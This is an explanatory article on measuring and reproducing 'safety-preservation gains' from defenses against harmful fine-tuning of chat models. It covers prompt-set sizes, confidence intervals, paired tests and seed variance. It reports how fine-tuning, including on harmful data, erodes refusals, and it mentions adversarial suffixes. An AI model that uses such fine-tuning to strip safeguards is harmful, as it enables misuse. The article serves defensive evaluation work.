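# Reproducibility of safety-preservation gains across model families and random seeds

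## What a safety-preservation gain is and how it is measured

Developers train chat models to refuse harmful requests, such as those for help with fraud. Many users then fine-tune these models, training them further on their own data to improve them at a particular job. Fine-tuning often weakens the refusals, even when the new data contain nothing harmful. Since 2023, researchers have published dozens of methods, called defenses, meant to keep refusals intact through fine-tuning. A defense's *safety-preservation gain* is how much lower the share of harmful answers is after fine-tuning with the defense than after the same fine-tuning without it.

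A paper that proposes a defense normally reports a gain of this kind. The gain may not appear again when another team repeats the test, retrains the model with a different random seed, or switches to a model from another developer.

### How models learn to refuse, and how they unlearn it

A language model first learns to predict the next word in a very large body of text. At that stage it answers many harmful requests. *Decoupling Safety into Orthogonal Subspace* (2025) lists three common ways to change this. Supervised fine-tuning trains the model on harmful requests paired with safe replies. Preference optimization trains it to favor the better of two replies to the same request. Reinforcement learning lets the model produce its own replies and rewards the safe ones.

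The preference pairs often come from the model itself. In *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026), the model answers each harmful prompt several times, and a prompt yields a training pair when the answers include both a refusal and an unsafe reply. For reinforcement learning, *Llama 2* (2023) describes how annotators wrote prompts likely to draw out unsafe behavior and picked the safest of several replies. Meta used those choices to train a second model to score replies for safety. An early version of Llama 2 wrote a scam email requesting 10,000 dollars when asked, but the version trained with the safety scores declined.

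In *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*, Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026) measured the effect on OLMo 3 7B, an open model with public checkpoints from each stage of training. On SORRY-Bench, a set of unsafe requests in 44 risk categories, the model gave harmful answers to 39.0% of requests before supervised fine-tuning and 3.0% after it. The rate rose during preference optimization and was 3.9% in the final Instruct model. Refusal is therefore a tendency in the weights that further training can strengthen or weaken, even when the model's own developer does the training.

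*Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (Qi, Zeng and colleagues, 2023) is the best-known demonstration that users can also weaken a model's safety by fine-tuning it. They gave each model 330 harmful prompts before and after fine-tuning, had GPT-4 rate every answer from 1 to 5 for harmfulness, and counted the share that got a 5. Fine-tuning on 100 explicitly harmful examples raised that share from 0.3% to 80.0% for Llama-2-7b-Chat. Harmless data also raised it, but by less. One pass over Alpaca, a general collection of instructions with answers, took the same model from 0.3% to 16.1%, and a similar collection called Dolly took it from 0.6% to 12.1%. OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo went from 5.5% to 31.8% on Alpaca.

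Researchers have not fully settled why harmless data has this effect. Qi and colleagues suggested that the model forgets its safety training, or that training for helpfulness conflicts with it. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) kept the questions in Alpaca and Dolly but replaced the human-written answers with ones the model itself had generated. Fine-tuning on these left the model far less harmful than fine-tuning on the originals, which suggests that the cause is the unfamiliar content of the answers rather than the mechanics of fine-tuning. Harmful data seems to act through two processes. *Harmful Fine-tuning Attacks and Defenses for Large Language Models*, a survey by Huang, Hu and colleagues (2024), shows that the model's error rises on its old safety examples and falls on harmful examples it has never seen.

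Fine-tuning on harmless tasks does not always erode safety. In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned four newer Llama and Qwen models on such tasks. Harmful answers became more common on average in the smallest model, Llama-3.2-1B. The two models with 8 billion parameters stayed about as harmful as before, and a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model that had started out fairly harmful became less so.

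### What LoRA changes in the weights

Many of these experiments use LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, which Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, introduced as a cheap alternative to retraining every weight. A language model consists largely of big tables of numbers, the weight matrices. LoRA freezes such a matrix, W₀, and adds a trainable correction to it. For an input x, the layer then computes

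h = W₀x + (α/r)·BAx

If W₀ has d rows and k columns, B has d rows and r columns, and A has r rows and k columns. The rank r is small, and α is a constant that sets the strength of the correction. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix and a rank of 16, A and B together hold 131,072 numbers, compared with almost 17 million in W₀. A correction of that size can still change a model's refusals substantially, a problem that *CSULoRA* (2026) aims to fix.

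B starts at zero, so the model is unchanged at the first step, but A starts at random values. The training seed, a number the experimenter picks, sets those values and usually the order of the training examples. Two runs with the same data and settings but different seeds therefore end with different weights. The product BA stays separate from W₀ until someone adds the two together, so a defense can inspect or alter the correction after training.

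### Defenses before, during and after fine-tuning

Huang and colleagues sort defenses mainly by the moment at which they act, and most of the field does the same.

An alignment-stage defense changes the safety training a model receives before release. Vaccine, one of the earliest, trains the model to keep giving safe replies under the worst disturbance of its internal representations within a fixed size limit, because later fine-tuning will also disturb them.

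A fine-tuning-stage defense changes the user's training run. SafeInstr mixes harmful requests with safe replies into the user's data.

A post-tuning defense changes the model's weights after fine-tuning. Safe LoRA takes the difference in weights between a chat model and its version from before safety training, and treats that difference as the safety-relevant directions. It then projects LoRA updates that stray too far from those directions onto them.

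Defenses at different stages suit different situations. An alignment-stage defense requires only one round of training by the developer, however many users later fine-tune the model, as *Antibody* (2026) notes. It is also the only kind that can be built into weights anyone may download, since downloaders cannot be forced to apply the other two. But it has to withstand fine-tuning its designers have not seen, and Huang and colleagues report that early defenses were sensitive to settings such as the learning rate and the number of passes over the data. A company that runs fine-tuning as a service can instead repair each model afterwards, whatever settings the customer chose. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models*, tested defenses from all the stages under one protocol and found that success depended jointly on the model's architecture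 and on whether it had already had safety training.

### The standard comparison

Almost every gain in the literature comes from the same kind of experiment. Researchers fine-tune two copies of a chat model, one with the defense and one without, then give both a few hundred harmful prompts. A judge, usually another language model, labels each answer as harmful or safe. The gain is the difference between the two copies' rates of harmful answers.

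Qi and colleagues ran an early version of this comparison with safety examples mixed into the training data. GPT-3.5 Turbo fine-tuned on Alpaca alone gave harmful answers to 31.8% of the prompts. With 500 safety examples added to Alpaca, the rate was 19.7%, a gain of 31.8 − 19.7 = 12.1 percentage points. The original model's rate was 5.5%, so the defense prevented a little under half of the increase, and the defended model still gave harmful answers well over three times as often as the original. With 1,000 safety examples the gain was smaller, at 9.7 points, but the two results differ by only about eight prompts out of 330, which chance alone can produce.

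Written out, the harmful-response rate R for n prompts and K sampled answers to each is

R = (1/nK) · Σᵢ Σₖ h(xᵢ, yᵢₖ)

where h is 1 if the judge labels answer yᵢₖ to prompt xᵢ as harmful, and 0 otherwise. The gain is

G = R(without defense) − R(with defense)

Many papers call R the attack success rate or the harmful score. G is a difference between two measurements, so it can change with the model, training seed, prompts, decoding, judge and training code, as well as with the defense.

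The first choice in measuring a gain is the model, because it determines how much refusal there is to lose. Some teams start from a finished chat model such as Llama-2-7B-chat. Others, according to a survey by Huang and colleagues, start from the version without safety training and teach it to refuse themselves. The survey's own demonstration used 1,000 examples for this. A defense may preserve these refusals better or worse than those trained by a commercial developer, and only a few models are commonly used for these tests.

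Decoding is the procedure that turns the model's probabilities into text. Its main setting is the temperature. At zero, the model always picks the most likely next word, and at higher values it picks less likely words more often. Fraser and colleagues list benchmark papers that used temperatures of 0.01, 0.7 and 1.0. Newer models also have a thinking mode, in which the model writes out its reasoning before it answers. When Latif and colleagues turned this mode on in Qwen3 1.7B without changing the weights, the rate of harmful final answers rose from 31.7% to 40.8%, a change as large as many safety-preservation gains.

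Papers use different judges. Some use a moderation model that flags harmful text, some have GPT-4 rate answers on a five-point scale, and some search answers for stock refusal phrases. Others report a StrongREJECT score, which rates from 0 to 1 how compliant, specific and convincing an answer is, so vague or useless answers score lower. Judges can also be wrong. Vishnubhotla and colleagues fine-tuned a Qwen model on multiple-choice science questions, after which it answered many harmful prompts with a single character. Llama Guard, a widely used moderation model from Meta, labeled many of those replies unsafe. A defense that only kept the model coherent would therefore have been credited with a safety-preservation gain. The same team drew its 1,840 harmful prompts from several collections and found that the choice of collection could also change the conclusion.

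Training code covers the rest of the run: which layers LoRA modifies, the rank, the learning rate, the number of passes over the data, and the numerical precision. Vishnubhotla and colleagues point out that the papers behind Safe LoRA and SaLoRA, a related fine-tuning-stage method, differ in most of these settings and in their prompts and judge. The difference between their published gains is therefore very weak evidence about which defense is better.

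A safety gain should also be reported with a measure of the model's usefulness, because a model that refuses everything has a harmful-response rate of zero, and so may a model whose defense stopped it from learning anything. Careful papers report accuracy on the user's task, and some also count refusals of harmless requests. Meta's developers found that Llama 2 refused harmless requests more often as they added safety data, especially when the prompts contained words like "bomb".

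### Repeatability, seed reproducibility and transfer

"The result replicates" can mean at least three things. *Repeatability* means the results agree when someone measures the same trained models again. Any variation then comes mainly from decoding noise, the differences between one model's answers to the same prompt on different occasions. *Seed reproducibility* means the results agree when someone retrains with the same recipe and another seed. Fraser and colleagues separate these two in their experiments. *Transfer* means the gain also appears in another model family (another developer's series of models) or at another model size.

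Suppose a laboratory tests two defenses, A and B, on a Llama model. The numbers here are invented, and each rate is the percentage of answers that are harmful.

| Test | No defense | With A | With B | Gain of A | Gain of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, seed 1 | 32 | 12 | 12 | 20 | 20 |
| The same trained models, sampled again | 31 | 12 | 13 | 19 | 18 |
| Llama, retrained with seed 2 | 30 | 27 | 11 | 3 | 19 |
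| Llama, retrained with seed 3 | 33 | 15 | 13 | 18 | 20 |
| Qwen, seed 1 | 28 | 9 | 26 | 19 | 2 |

A paper that reported only the first row would present A and B as equals. Both are repeatable, but A's 20 points are partly due to a lucky seed, and with seed 2 it does almost nothing. Its 19 points on Qwen suggest that it transfers, but they come from a single run, and another seed might reduce them to 3 as well. B's gain persists under every seed on Llama but nearly disappears on Qwen, so it is reproducible across seeds but does not transfer, at least on the one run available.

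Repeatability is the easiest of the three to check and the least informative. At a temperature of zero, the same model gives practically the same answers every time, so a result can be perfectly repeatable even if a second training run would not reproduce it. Testing seed reproducibility requires training again with a different seed, and the laboratory should retrain the undefended model as well as the defended one, because both rates in the subtraction depend on the seed. Testing transfer means repeating this work for every model.

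A defense can work on a new model and still show only a small gain there. If the model gives few harmful answers even after undefended fine-tuning, the defense has little room to reduce them. This is called the floor effect. For example, if the undefended Qwen model in the table had answered only 3% of the harmful prompts, no defense could have gained more than three percentage points on it.

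## What a few hundred test prompts can and cannot show

Most published gains come from tests with between 240 and 700 harmful prompts. Those prompts are a sample of the requests people could make, and another sample of the same size would have given a somewhat different harmful-response rate. With this many prompts, this sampling error is too small to account for a gain of 20 percentage points, but it can easily reverse the ranking of two good defenses.

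### The usual prompt sets

HarmBench has 320 test prompts. *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning* (Ruellan and Benavides-Prado, 2026) used 240 of them, dropping those about copyright as some earlier researchers had done. StrongREJECT, which is a prompt set as well as a score, has 313 prompts that the major developers' models refused and whose answers a person could check (Souly, Lu and colleagues, 2024, *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*). Qi and colleagues used 330 prompts in 11 categories, a set now called HEx-PHI. *SORRY-Bench* (2024) has 440, ten for each of 44 topics. AdvBench has 520, all written by a language model. The experiments in *Antibody* use 699 prompts from BeaverTails-Evaluation.

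Some tests use fewer prompts than the set contains. SaLoRA, for instance, needs harmful prompts to build its safety module, so a team comparing it with other defenses on AdvBench has to set aside some of the AdvBench prompts. One such comparison, discussed below, used 138 prompts for this purpose and tested on the other 382.

### How far a measured rate can stray

Suppose a model would give harmful answers to a share p of all prompts of a certain kind, and a test draws n of them at random. The label for each answer is 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise. Its variance is p(1 − p)² + (1 − p)p², which simplifies to p(1 − p). Averaging n independent labels divides the variance by n, and the square root of the result is the standard error:

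SE = √(p(1 − p)/n)

About 95% of such tests give a rate within 1.96 standard errors of the true rate, p. If p is 10% and the test has 240 prompts, the standard error is √(0.1 × 0.9/240), or 1.9 percentage points, so the 95% interval extends 3.8 points on either side of p.

A gain is a difference between two rates, and each rate has its own sampling error. If the two models answered separate samples of prompts, the variances add. For two rates near 10%, this makes the interval for the gain about 1.4 times as wide as the interval for one rate.

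| Prompt set | Prompts | 95% interval for one rate of 10% | 95% interval for the gap between two such rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench without copyright | 240 | ±3.8 points | ±5.4 points |
| StrongREJECT | 313 | ±3.3 | ±4.7 |
| HEx-PHI | 330 | ±3.2 | ±4.6 |
| AdvBench without 138 prompts | 382 | ±3.0 | ±4.3 |
| SORRY-Bench | 440 | ±2.8 | ±4.0 |
| AdvBench | 520 | ±2.6 | ±3.6 |
| BeaverTails-Evaluation | 699 | ±2.2 | ±3.1 |

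The largest set has nearly three times as many prompts as the smallest, but its interval is only about 40% narrower. Halving the interval takes four times as many prompts.

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024), a widely used guide to statistics for language-model tests, treats the questions as a sample from an imagined, unlimited population of similar questions, although nobody draws harmful prompts at random from a list of all possible ones. The interval therefore estimates how much the rate would change with more prompts of the same kind. It does not cover prompts written in another style, a different judge, or retraining the model with another seed, which Fraser and colleagues found can change the rate noticeably.

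Collecting several answers to each prompt helps less than adding prompts. Miller splits the variance of a score into a part due to the choice of prompts and a part due to randomness in the answers. Collecting K answers per prompt divides the second part by K and leaves the first unchanged. In Miller's example, where the probability of a correct answer is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across prompts, two answers per prompt cut the total variance by a third, and no number of answers can cut it by more than two thirds. A test with 240 prompts and five answers to each still has only 240 independent prompts, so the standard error has to be calculated from the 240 per-prompt averages.

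Setting the temperature to zero removes the randomness in the answers, but Miller advises against using it for this purpose because it can make the prompts differ more from one another. A prompt that gets a harmful answer 60% of the time at normal temperature may get one every time at zero, while a prompt that gets one 40% of the time may never get one. In one of Miller's examples, the variance between questions triples.

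The formula p(1 − p) also applies only to yes-or-no labels. StrongREJECT scores can fall anywhere between 0 and 1, so the standard error of their mean should come from their measured spread.

### Rates near zero

The usual formula fails when the rate is close to zero, as it is with good defenses. Because p is unknown, researchers put the measured rate into the formula. If a model gives no harmful answers to 240 prompts, the standard error is zero and the interval runs from 0% to 0%, as if the test had proved the model perfectly safe. With two harmful answers, the interval runs from −0.3% to 2.0%, which includes impossible negative rates. *Learning the Error Patterns of Language Models* (2026) reprints a conference checklist that warns authors about error bars of this kind.

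A test with no harmful answers still puts an upper limit on the true rate of harmful answers. If that rate is p, the chance that all n answers are safe is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives a limit of 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is very nearly 3/n. Zero harmful answers to 240 prompts are therefore compatible with a true rate of up to about 1.3%, and zero to 699 prompts with up to about 0.4%. This limit puts the whole 5% risk of error on one side. An exact two-sided interval puts 2.5% on each side, which raises the upper limit to about 3.7/n.

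For small rates above zero, the Wilson interval is a good general choice. It contains every true rate p that would put the measured rate R within 1.96 standard errors, with the standard error calculated from p instead of from R. Solving for p gives

(R + z²/2n ± z·√(R(1 − R)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

with z = 1.96. This interval never goes below zero or shrinks to nothing. For two harmful answers out of 240 it runs from 0.2% to 3.0%, and for none it runs from 0% to 1.6%.

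Researchers disagree about how much this matters in general. Miller recommends the ordinary standard error, which relies on the central limit theorem. Under this theorem, the average of many independent measurements follows a bell curve, however the individual measurements are distributed. The method is simple and extends easily to grouped questions and comparisons between models. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, argue that many current test sets are too small for it. They simulated 80,000 test results with known true scores and checked how often each kind of interval contained the true one. With 100 questions, the ordinary 95% interval contained it only 92.5% of the time, and with fewer questions it did so less often. Bootstrap intervals, which come from resampling the same data, were also too narrow.

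Wilson and Bayesian intervals both did well in these simulations. The Bayesian method starts by treating every rate as equally likely, then updates on the test results. For S harmful answers out of n, the updated distribution is Beta(1 + S, 1 + n − S), and the interval is its middle 95%. Bowyer and colleagues do not dispute that the ordinary method usually works when its assumptions hold, but they argue that nobody can say in advance how many questions are enough and that the alternatives are just as easy to compute.

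For harmful-prompt tests, the reliability of the ordinary interval depends more on the number of harmful answers than on the number of prompts. With 24 harmful answers out of 240, the ordinary interval is 6.2% to 13.8% and the Wilson interval is 6.8% to 14.4%, so the choice hardly matters. But at a true rate of 0.5%, 30% of tests with 240 prompts would find no harmful answers. The ordinary interval for each of those tests would be 0% to 0%, so the "95%" interval would contain the true rate only about 70% of the time. Miller's method is therefore fine for most undefended models, but a Wilson or Bayesian interval is safer for defended ones. *Breaking the Assumptions* (2026), an audit of defenses against jailbreak prompts, uses Wilson intervals throughout because several of its rates are near 0 or 1.

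### Six harmful answers against thirteen

The 382-prompt comparison comes from *Curvature-Aware Safety Restoration In LLMs Fine-Tuning* (Bach, Nguyen-Tang and colleagues, 2025), which proposes a defense applied after fine-tuning. The defense adjusts the LoRA weights to make harmful text less likely while limiting the loss of performance on the user's task. After training on Dolly, Qwen 2.5 7B gave harmful answers to 24.7% of the prompts with plain LoRA, 3.4% with SaLoRA and 1.5% with the new defense. The paper calls the last figure "substantially lower" than SaLoRA's. Its results table gives one percentage for each method and model, without confidence intervals.

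The 23.2-point gain over plain LoRA is not in doubt, since its 95% interval is about 4.5 points either way. The lead over SaLoRA is much less certain because it amounts to about seven answers out of 382. SaLoRA's rate of 3.4% is 13 answers, and the 1.5% it is compared with is closest to six, although six would be 1.6%.

Fisher's exact test is a standard way to judge such a difference. It gives the probability that the 19 harmful answers, if distributed at random among the 764 answers from the two models, would split at least as unevenly as 6 to 13. That probability is about 16% (p = 0.16), well above the conventional limit of 5%. With five harmful answers instead of six, p would be 0.09. Bowyer and colleagues note that Fisher's test is conservative, meaning it tends to understate the evidence for a difference. A test based on the normal approximation gives p = 0.10 for six against thirteen,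 still above the limit.

An interval is more informative than a p-value here. The hybrid score interval, which Bowyer and colleagues mention, combines the two Wilson intervals. It places SaLoRA's rate between 0.5 points below and 4.3 points above the new defense's. A Bayesian calculation with no prior preference gives about a 94% probability that the new defense has the lower true rate. The result therefore favors the new defense, but a lead of this size could be due to chance.

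On Llama 3.1 8B, one of the other two models in the paper, the new defense scored 3.0% and SaLoRA 8.1%, or about 11 answers against 31, and Fisher's test gives a p-value below 0.01. On the other model, Llama 2 7B, both scored 0%, as did Safe LoRA. The true rate for each of the three defenses could be as high as 0.8%, so these results do not show how they rank.

### Comparing answers prompt by prompt

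Both models answered the same 382 prompts, some of which are harder to refuse than others. Fisher's test treats the two sets of answers as if they came from unrelated prompts, whereas a paired test compares the two models' answers to each prompt.

McNemar's test is the usual paired test for yes-or-no labels. It excludes prompts on which both models got the same label, since these don't help determine which model is safer, and uses only the prompts that exactly one model answered harmfully. If the models are equally safe, each remaining prompt is equally likely to count against either model, like a fair coin toss. The exact version of the test calculates the probability that fair tosses would give a split at least as lopsided as the one observed.

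In the Qwen comparison, SaLoRA's 13 harmful answers and the new defense's six may involve mostly the same prompts or entirely different ones. The published rates are the same either way, but the p-value is not:

| Harmful answers from both | Only from SaLoRA | Only from the new defense | Exact McNemar p |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 prompts | 7 | 0 | 0.016 |
| 5 | 8 | 1 | 0.039 |
| 4 | 9 | 2 | 0.065 |
| 3 | 10 | 3 | 0.092 |
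| 0 | 13 | 6 | 0.17 |

If at least five of the six prompts that got past the new defense also got past SaLoRA, the difference would be significant at the 5% level. This is quite possible, since two defended copies of one model may well fail on the same difficult prompts. But nobody can tell from the percentages alone, because the test requires both models' labels for every prompt, matched by prompt. Here, that means two lists of 382 zeros and ones.

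The other test conditions have to match as well. *PACE* (2026), a paper on access controls for AI agents that use tools, specifies an exact McNemar test on identical cases with identical decoding settings. *Breaking the Assumptions* treats its prompts as independent and uses unpaired tests.

Pairing helps with graded scores too. If two models' scores on the same questions have variances V₁ and V₂ and covariance C, the variance of their average difference is (V₁ + V₂ − 2C)/n. When the same questions are hard for both models, C is larger and the error is smaller. With equal variances and a correlation of 0.5, pairing halves the variance without adding questions. (Miller gives a reduction of one third for this case, which is an arithmetic slip.) Bowyer and colleagues agree that paired comparisons are more precise, but they found that paired intervals based on the normal approximation are too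 narrow on small sets. The exact McNemar test does not use that approximation.

### How many prompts a comparison needs

A test can miss a real difference because it has too few prompts. Its power is the probability that it detects a difference of a given size, and researchers commonly aim for 80%. For two unpaired rates p₁ and p₂ and a significance level of 5%, the number of prompts needed for each model is approximately

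n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The 1.96 comes from the 5% significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% power. To compare rates of 10% and 5%, the bracket is 0.09 + 0.0475 = 0.1375 and the squared difference is 0.0025, so n is about 430. SORRY-Bench is just large enough. With HarmBench's 240 prompts, the power is only about 55%, so nearly half of such tests would miss a real halving of the rate.

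| Rates to tell apart | Prompts per model, unpaired |
|---|---|
| 30% and 10% | about 60 |
| 20% and 10% | about 200 |
| 10% and 5% | about 430 |
| 3.4% and 1.5% | about 1,000 |
| 5% and 3% | about 1,500 |
| 2% and 1% | about 2,300 |
| 10% and 8% | about 3,200 |

The usual sets are therefore large enough to show that a strong defense works, but too small to rank strong defenses whose rates differ by a point or two. For general tests, Miller calculates that detecting a 3-point difference takes 969 questions even with a paired analysis, and suggests that new test sets should have at least 1,000. The figure of 969 uses the miscalculated variance mentioned above, and the corrected figure is about 730.

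Pairing can lower these numbers considerably. Suppose again that the failure rates are 10% and 5%. If the safer model fails only on prompts where the other also fails, about 150 prompts are enough for 80% power. If the other model shares half of the safer model's failures, about 310 prompts are enough. If the two models fail independently, pairing does not reduce the number of prompts needed.

### Near-duplicate prompts

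All these calculations count each prompt as separate evidence, but some sets contain many near-duplicates. Souly and colleagues noticed that 24 of AdvBench's 520 prompts ask for bomb-making instructions. Golchin and Wetter (2026), in *Intent Laundering*, measured the similarity between every pair of prompts. At a threshold of 0.95, more than 45% of AdvBench's prompts had a near-identical partner. At 0.85, only about 11% were unique, compared with nearly 94% in an equally large sample of school math problems. HarmBench had far fewer near-duplicates, with 16% of its prompts duplicated at the 0.85 threshold.

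Survey statisticians have a standard formula for the cost of such groups. If the prompts come in groups of m, and labels within a group have a correlation of ρ, the variance of the measured rate grows by the design effect:

1 + (m − 1)ρ

The effective sample size is the number of prompts divided by the design effect. It equals the number of prompts when ρ = 0 and the number of groups when ρ = 1.

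In *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, Qiu (2026) tested this reasoning on math problems generated from templates, where variants of a template differ only in details. Scores had a standard deviation of 2.7 points on 100 problems from 100 templates, but 9.2 points on 100 problems made up of 10 variants from each of 10 templates. The correlation within templates was about 0.74. The simple formula somewhat underestimated the increase because the 100 templates were a large part of a small pool, which made that sample unusually precise. Grouping mattered much less on a set of programming tasks grouped by software project, where the typical correlation was only 0.03.

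The effect on AdvBench depends on how often a model treats similar prompts alike. Golchin and Wetter count each group of duplicates as one malicious request, which assumes ρ = 1. That may be too strict for a model whose refusals have been weakened by fine-tuning, since small changes of wording could then decide whether it refuses. With groups of four and ρ = 0.5, for example, the design effect is 1 + 3 × 0.5 = 2.5, so the 520 prompts give as much information as 208 independent ones. The interval at a 10% rate widens from ±2.6 to ±4.1 points, making it wider than the interval from HarmBench's 240 prompts would be if they were all distinct.

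For the same reason, rephrasing prompts adds less evidence than it seems to. *SORRY-Bench* rewrites each of its 440 prompts in 20 ways, which adds 8,800 prompts. If results on rewrites of the same prompt had a correlation of 0.5, those 8,800 would provide only as much evidence as about 840 independent prompts.

Differences in difficulty between topics, however, do not make results less stable when the design of the test fixes the topics. A new edition of SORRY-Bench, for example, would again have ten prompts on each of the same 44 topics. Qiu demonstrated this effect on a math benchmark, where ordinary 95% intervals contained the true score only 58% of the time when the mix of subjects and difficulty levels changed from sample to sample, but 99% of the time when the mix stayed fixed.

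The simplest remedy for near-duplicates is to keep one prompt from each group. Another is to use a clustered standard error, which accounts for correlations within groups. Miller found that on one reading test, with many questions about each passage, the clustered error was three times as large as the ordinary one. Bowyer and colleagues and Qiu both point out that clustered errors become unreliable when there are few groups. Qiu's solution is to estimate ρ from earlier results on other questions and use it to widen the interval. For the 10-template samples, this restored nearly the nominal coverage, while resampling whole templates from the test itself reached only 85%.

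### Choosing the best result

A paper rarely reports a single comparison. Researchers may try several strengths of the defense, several learning rates and several checkpoints from one training run, then report whichever had the lowest harmful-response rate, so the reported rate will be low partly by luck.

Suppose ten settings all have a true rate of 10%, and each is tested on its own sample of 240 prompts. The standard error is 1.9 points, and the lowest of the ten measured rates is on average about 1.5 standard errors below the true rate. The best-looking setting will show a rate of around 7%, an apparent gain of three points over nine settings that are just as good. If all ten are tested on the same prompts, their errors are partly shared, because an easy set of prompts lowers every measured rate. With a correlation of 0.5 between the measured rates, the apparent gain shrinks to about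 two points. Retesting the best-looking setting on the same prompts will tend to reproduce this gain.

Very low rates are especially prone to this. *Antibody* compares its defense with three others after fine-tuning on harmless math problems, averaging over three training runs. Antibody and Lisa, which alternates between the user's data and safety examples, both score 0.95%. Vaccine scores 1.29%, and Booster, another alignment-stage defense, scores 1.38%. These rates correspond to about 20, 20, 27 and 29 harmful answers out of 2,097 answers to only 699 different prompts, so the order of the four could easily change with new prompts. When a fifth of the training data was harmful, the rates were 1.24% for Antibody, 5.86% for Lisa and 9.06% for Booster, and these gaps are too large to be sampling error.

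Reporting only significant differences also exaggerates them. If one defense has a true rate of 10% and another 8%, a test with 240 prompts per model will show a significant difference only when the measured gap exceeds about five points. Every significant result in favor of the better defense will therefore show a lead at least two and a half times the true one.

Without a correction, ten independent comparisons between equally good defenses, each tested at the 0.05 level, have a 40% chance of producing at least one "significant" difference. The Holm correction, which *PACE* also specifies, sets a stricter standard for significance. With k comparisons, the smallest p-value has to be below 0.05/k, the next smallest below 0.05/(k − 1), and so on until one fails.

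To measure the winner's rate more accurately, which the correction does not do, researchers can choose the settings on some of the prompts and report the rate on the rest. Near-duplicates have to stay on the same side of the split, or the held-out prompts will mostly repeat the ones used for choosing. Qiu first split the math templates within each difficulty level, but later found that most of the original questions used in one part also appeared in the other, through templates at a different level.

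## Retraining the same model with different random seeds

A confidence interval computed over prompts leaves out the variation between training runs. In 2025, Fraser and colleagues at the National Research Council Canada measured that variation by training each of their models five times.

### Two models, two datasets, five seeds

The models were Meta's Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral AI's Mistral-7B-v0.3. The team fine-tuned each on versions of Dolly and Alpaca without safety-related questions, cutting Alpaca to Dolly's size of 14,624 examples. They trained each combination of model and dataset five times with LoRA, changing only the seed, and saved the model after each of five passes over the data, which makes 2 × 2 × 5 × 5 = 100 saved models. The paper's total is 150, and the other 50 appear to be the Llama models trained on self-generated answers, again with two datasets, five seeds and five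 passes.

The main 100 models answered the 440 SORRY-Bench prompts at temperatures of 0 and 0.7. SORRY-Bench's own judge, a Mistral model trained on 2,640 human-labeled answers, classified whether each reply fulfilled the request.

It is unclear which versions of the two models the team started from. The paper describes both as instruction-tuned, meaning already trained to follow requests, but it links to the repositories for the pretrained versions instead of those with "Instruct" in their names. Nothing else in the paper shows which versions were used. A pretrained model may fulfill few harmful requests because it rambles instead of answering. If the team used pretrained versions, part of the rise in harmful answers came from learning to follow instructions, not from losing refusals. The differences between seeds are real either way, but they may not be the same size in a chat model with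 thorough safety training.

### Sampling one model again

Fraser and colleagues first checked repeatability by running the whole test five times, at a temperature of 0.7, on each original model and on one fine-tuned copy of each kind. The results generally varied more for the fine-tuned models than for the originals. One fine-tuned Llama model, asked to insult Asian students, rebuked the user in one sample and wrote xenophobic abuse in another.

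*The Instability of Safety* (Larsen, 2026; first released in December 2025) examined this kind of flip. It involved no fine-tuning, so its seeds control only the sampling of answers. Each of four chat models answered 876 harmful prompts from AdvBench and HarmBench 20 times, with five seeds at each of four temperatures, for a total of 70,080 answers. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku labeled each answer as refusal, partial compliance or compliance. A prompt counts as flipped if its answers did not all get the same label.

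| Model | Flipped, all 20 answers | Flipped, five answers at temperature 0 | Flipped, five answers at temperature 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 18.4% | 4.9% | 12.6% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 26.3% | 9.2% | 22.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 27.3% | 5.1% | 23.6% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 27.7% | 12.0% | 18.4% |

The average over all 20 answers is 24.9%, but many of these flips are between refusal and partial compliance. The average falls to 17.8% if partial compliance counts as compliance and to 11.4% if it counts as refusal. Requests for copyrighted text were by far the least stable.

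Flips can occur even at temperature 0, where the model should always pick the same words, because tiny rounding differences on the graphics processors can change a word and make the rest of the answer diverge. Llama 3.1 gave five identical answers to 73% of the prompts, but Qwen 2.5 did so for only 18%. The judge, Claude, also added noise by labeling the answers inconsistently for nine of the 154 prompts to which Qwen 2.5 gave five identical answers.

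The overall harmful-response rate can be stable even when the flip rate is high. Some prompts flip toward compliance and others toward refusal, and over many prompts these largely cancel. Suppose a quarter of the 876 prompts were coin tosses and the rest never changed. The standard deviation of the overall rate would be √(0.25 × 0.25/876), or 0.8 percentage points. Larsen recommends one answer per prompt at temperature 0, three at low temperatures and more at higher ones. This is good advice for determining how a model treats a particular prompt, but following it is less necessary when measuring the overall rate.

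Random differences cancel out less when a test has fewer prompts. *From Detection to Refusal* (2026), which proposes strengthening refusals by rescaling some of a model's weights, repeated its test five times on six models with only 100 prompts. The prompts had suffixes that an algorithm had optimized to defeat refusals, and the search for those suffixes is also partly random. The standard deviation between repeats was as high as 4.8 points. The defense's gains were much larger, but a gap of a few points between two single results in such a test is weak evidence of a real difference.

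### Training it again

The team also compared the five models that differed only in their training seed. At temperature 0, nearly all the variation between them comes from training, and at 0.7 decoding noise adds to it. The spread was widest for Llama after four passes over Dolly, where the harmful-response rate was 73% with one seed and 82% with another, a difference of about 40 prompts out of 440.

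Decoding noise is unlikely to explain most of the 9-point spread. With one answer per prompt and a rate near 78%, the standard deviation from decoding noise is at most 2 points. Five draws from a normal distribution span 2.3 standard deviations on average, so a 9-point spread suggests a standard deviation of nearly 4 points. But this was the widest of many spreads, so the typical standard deviation is probably lower.

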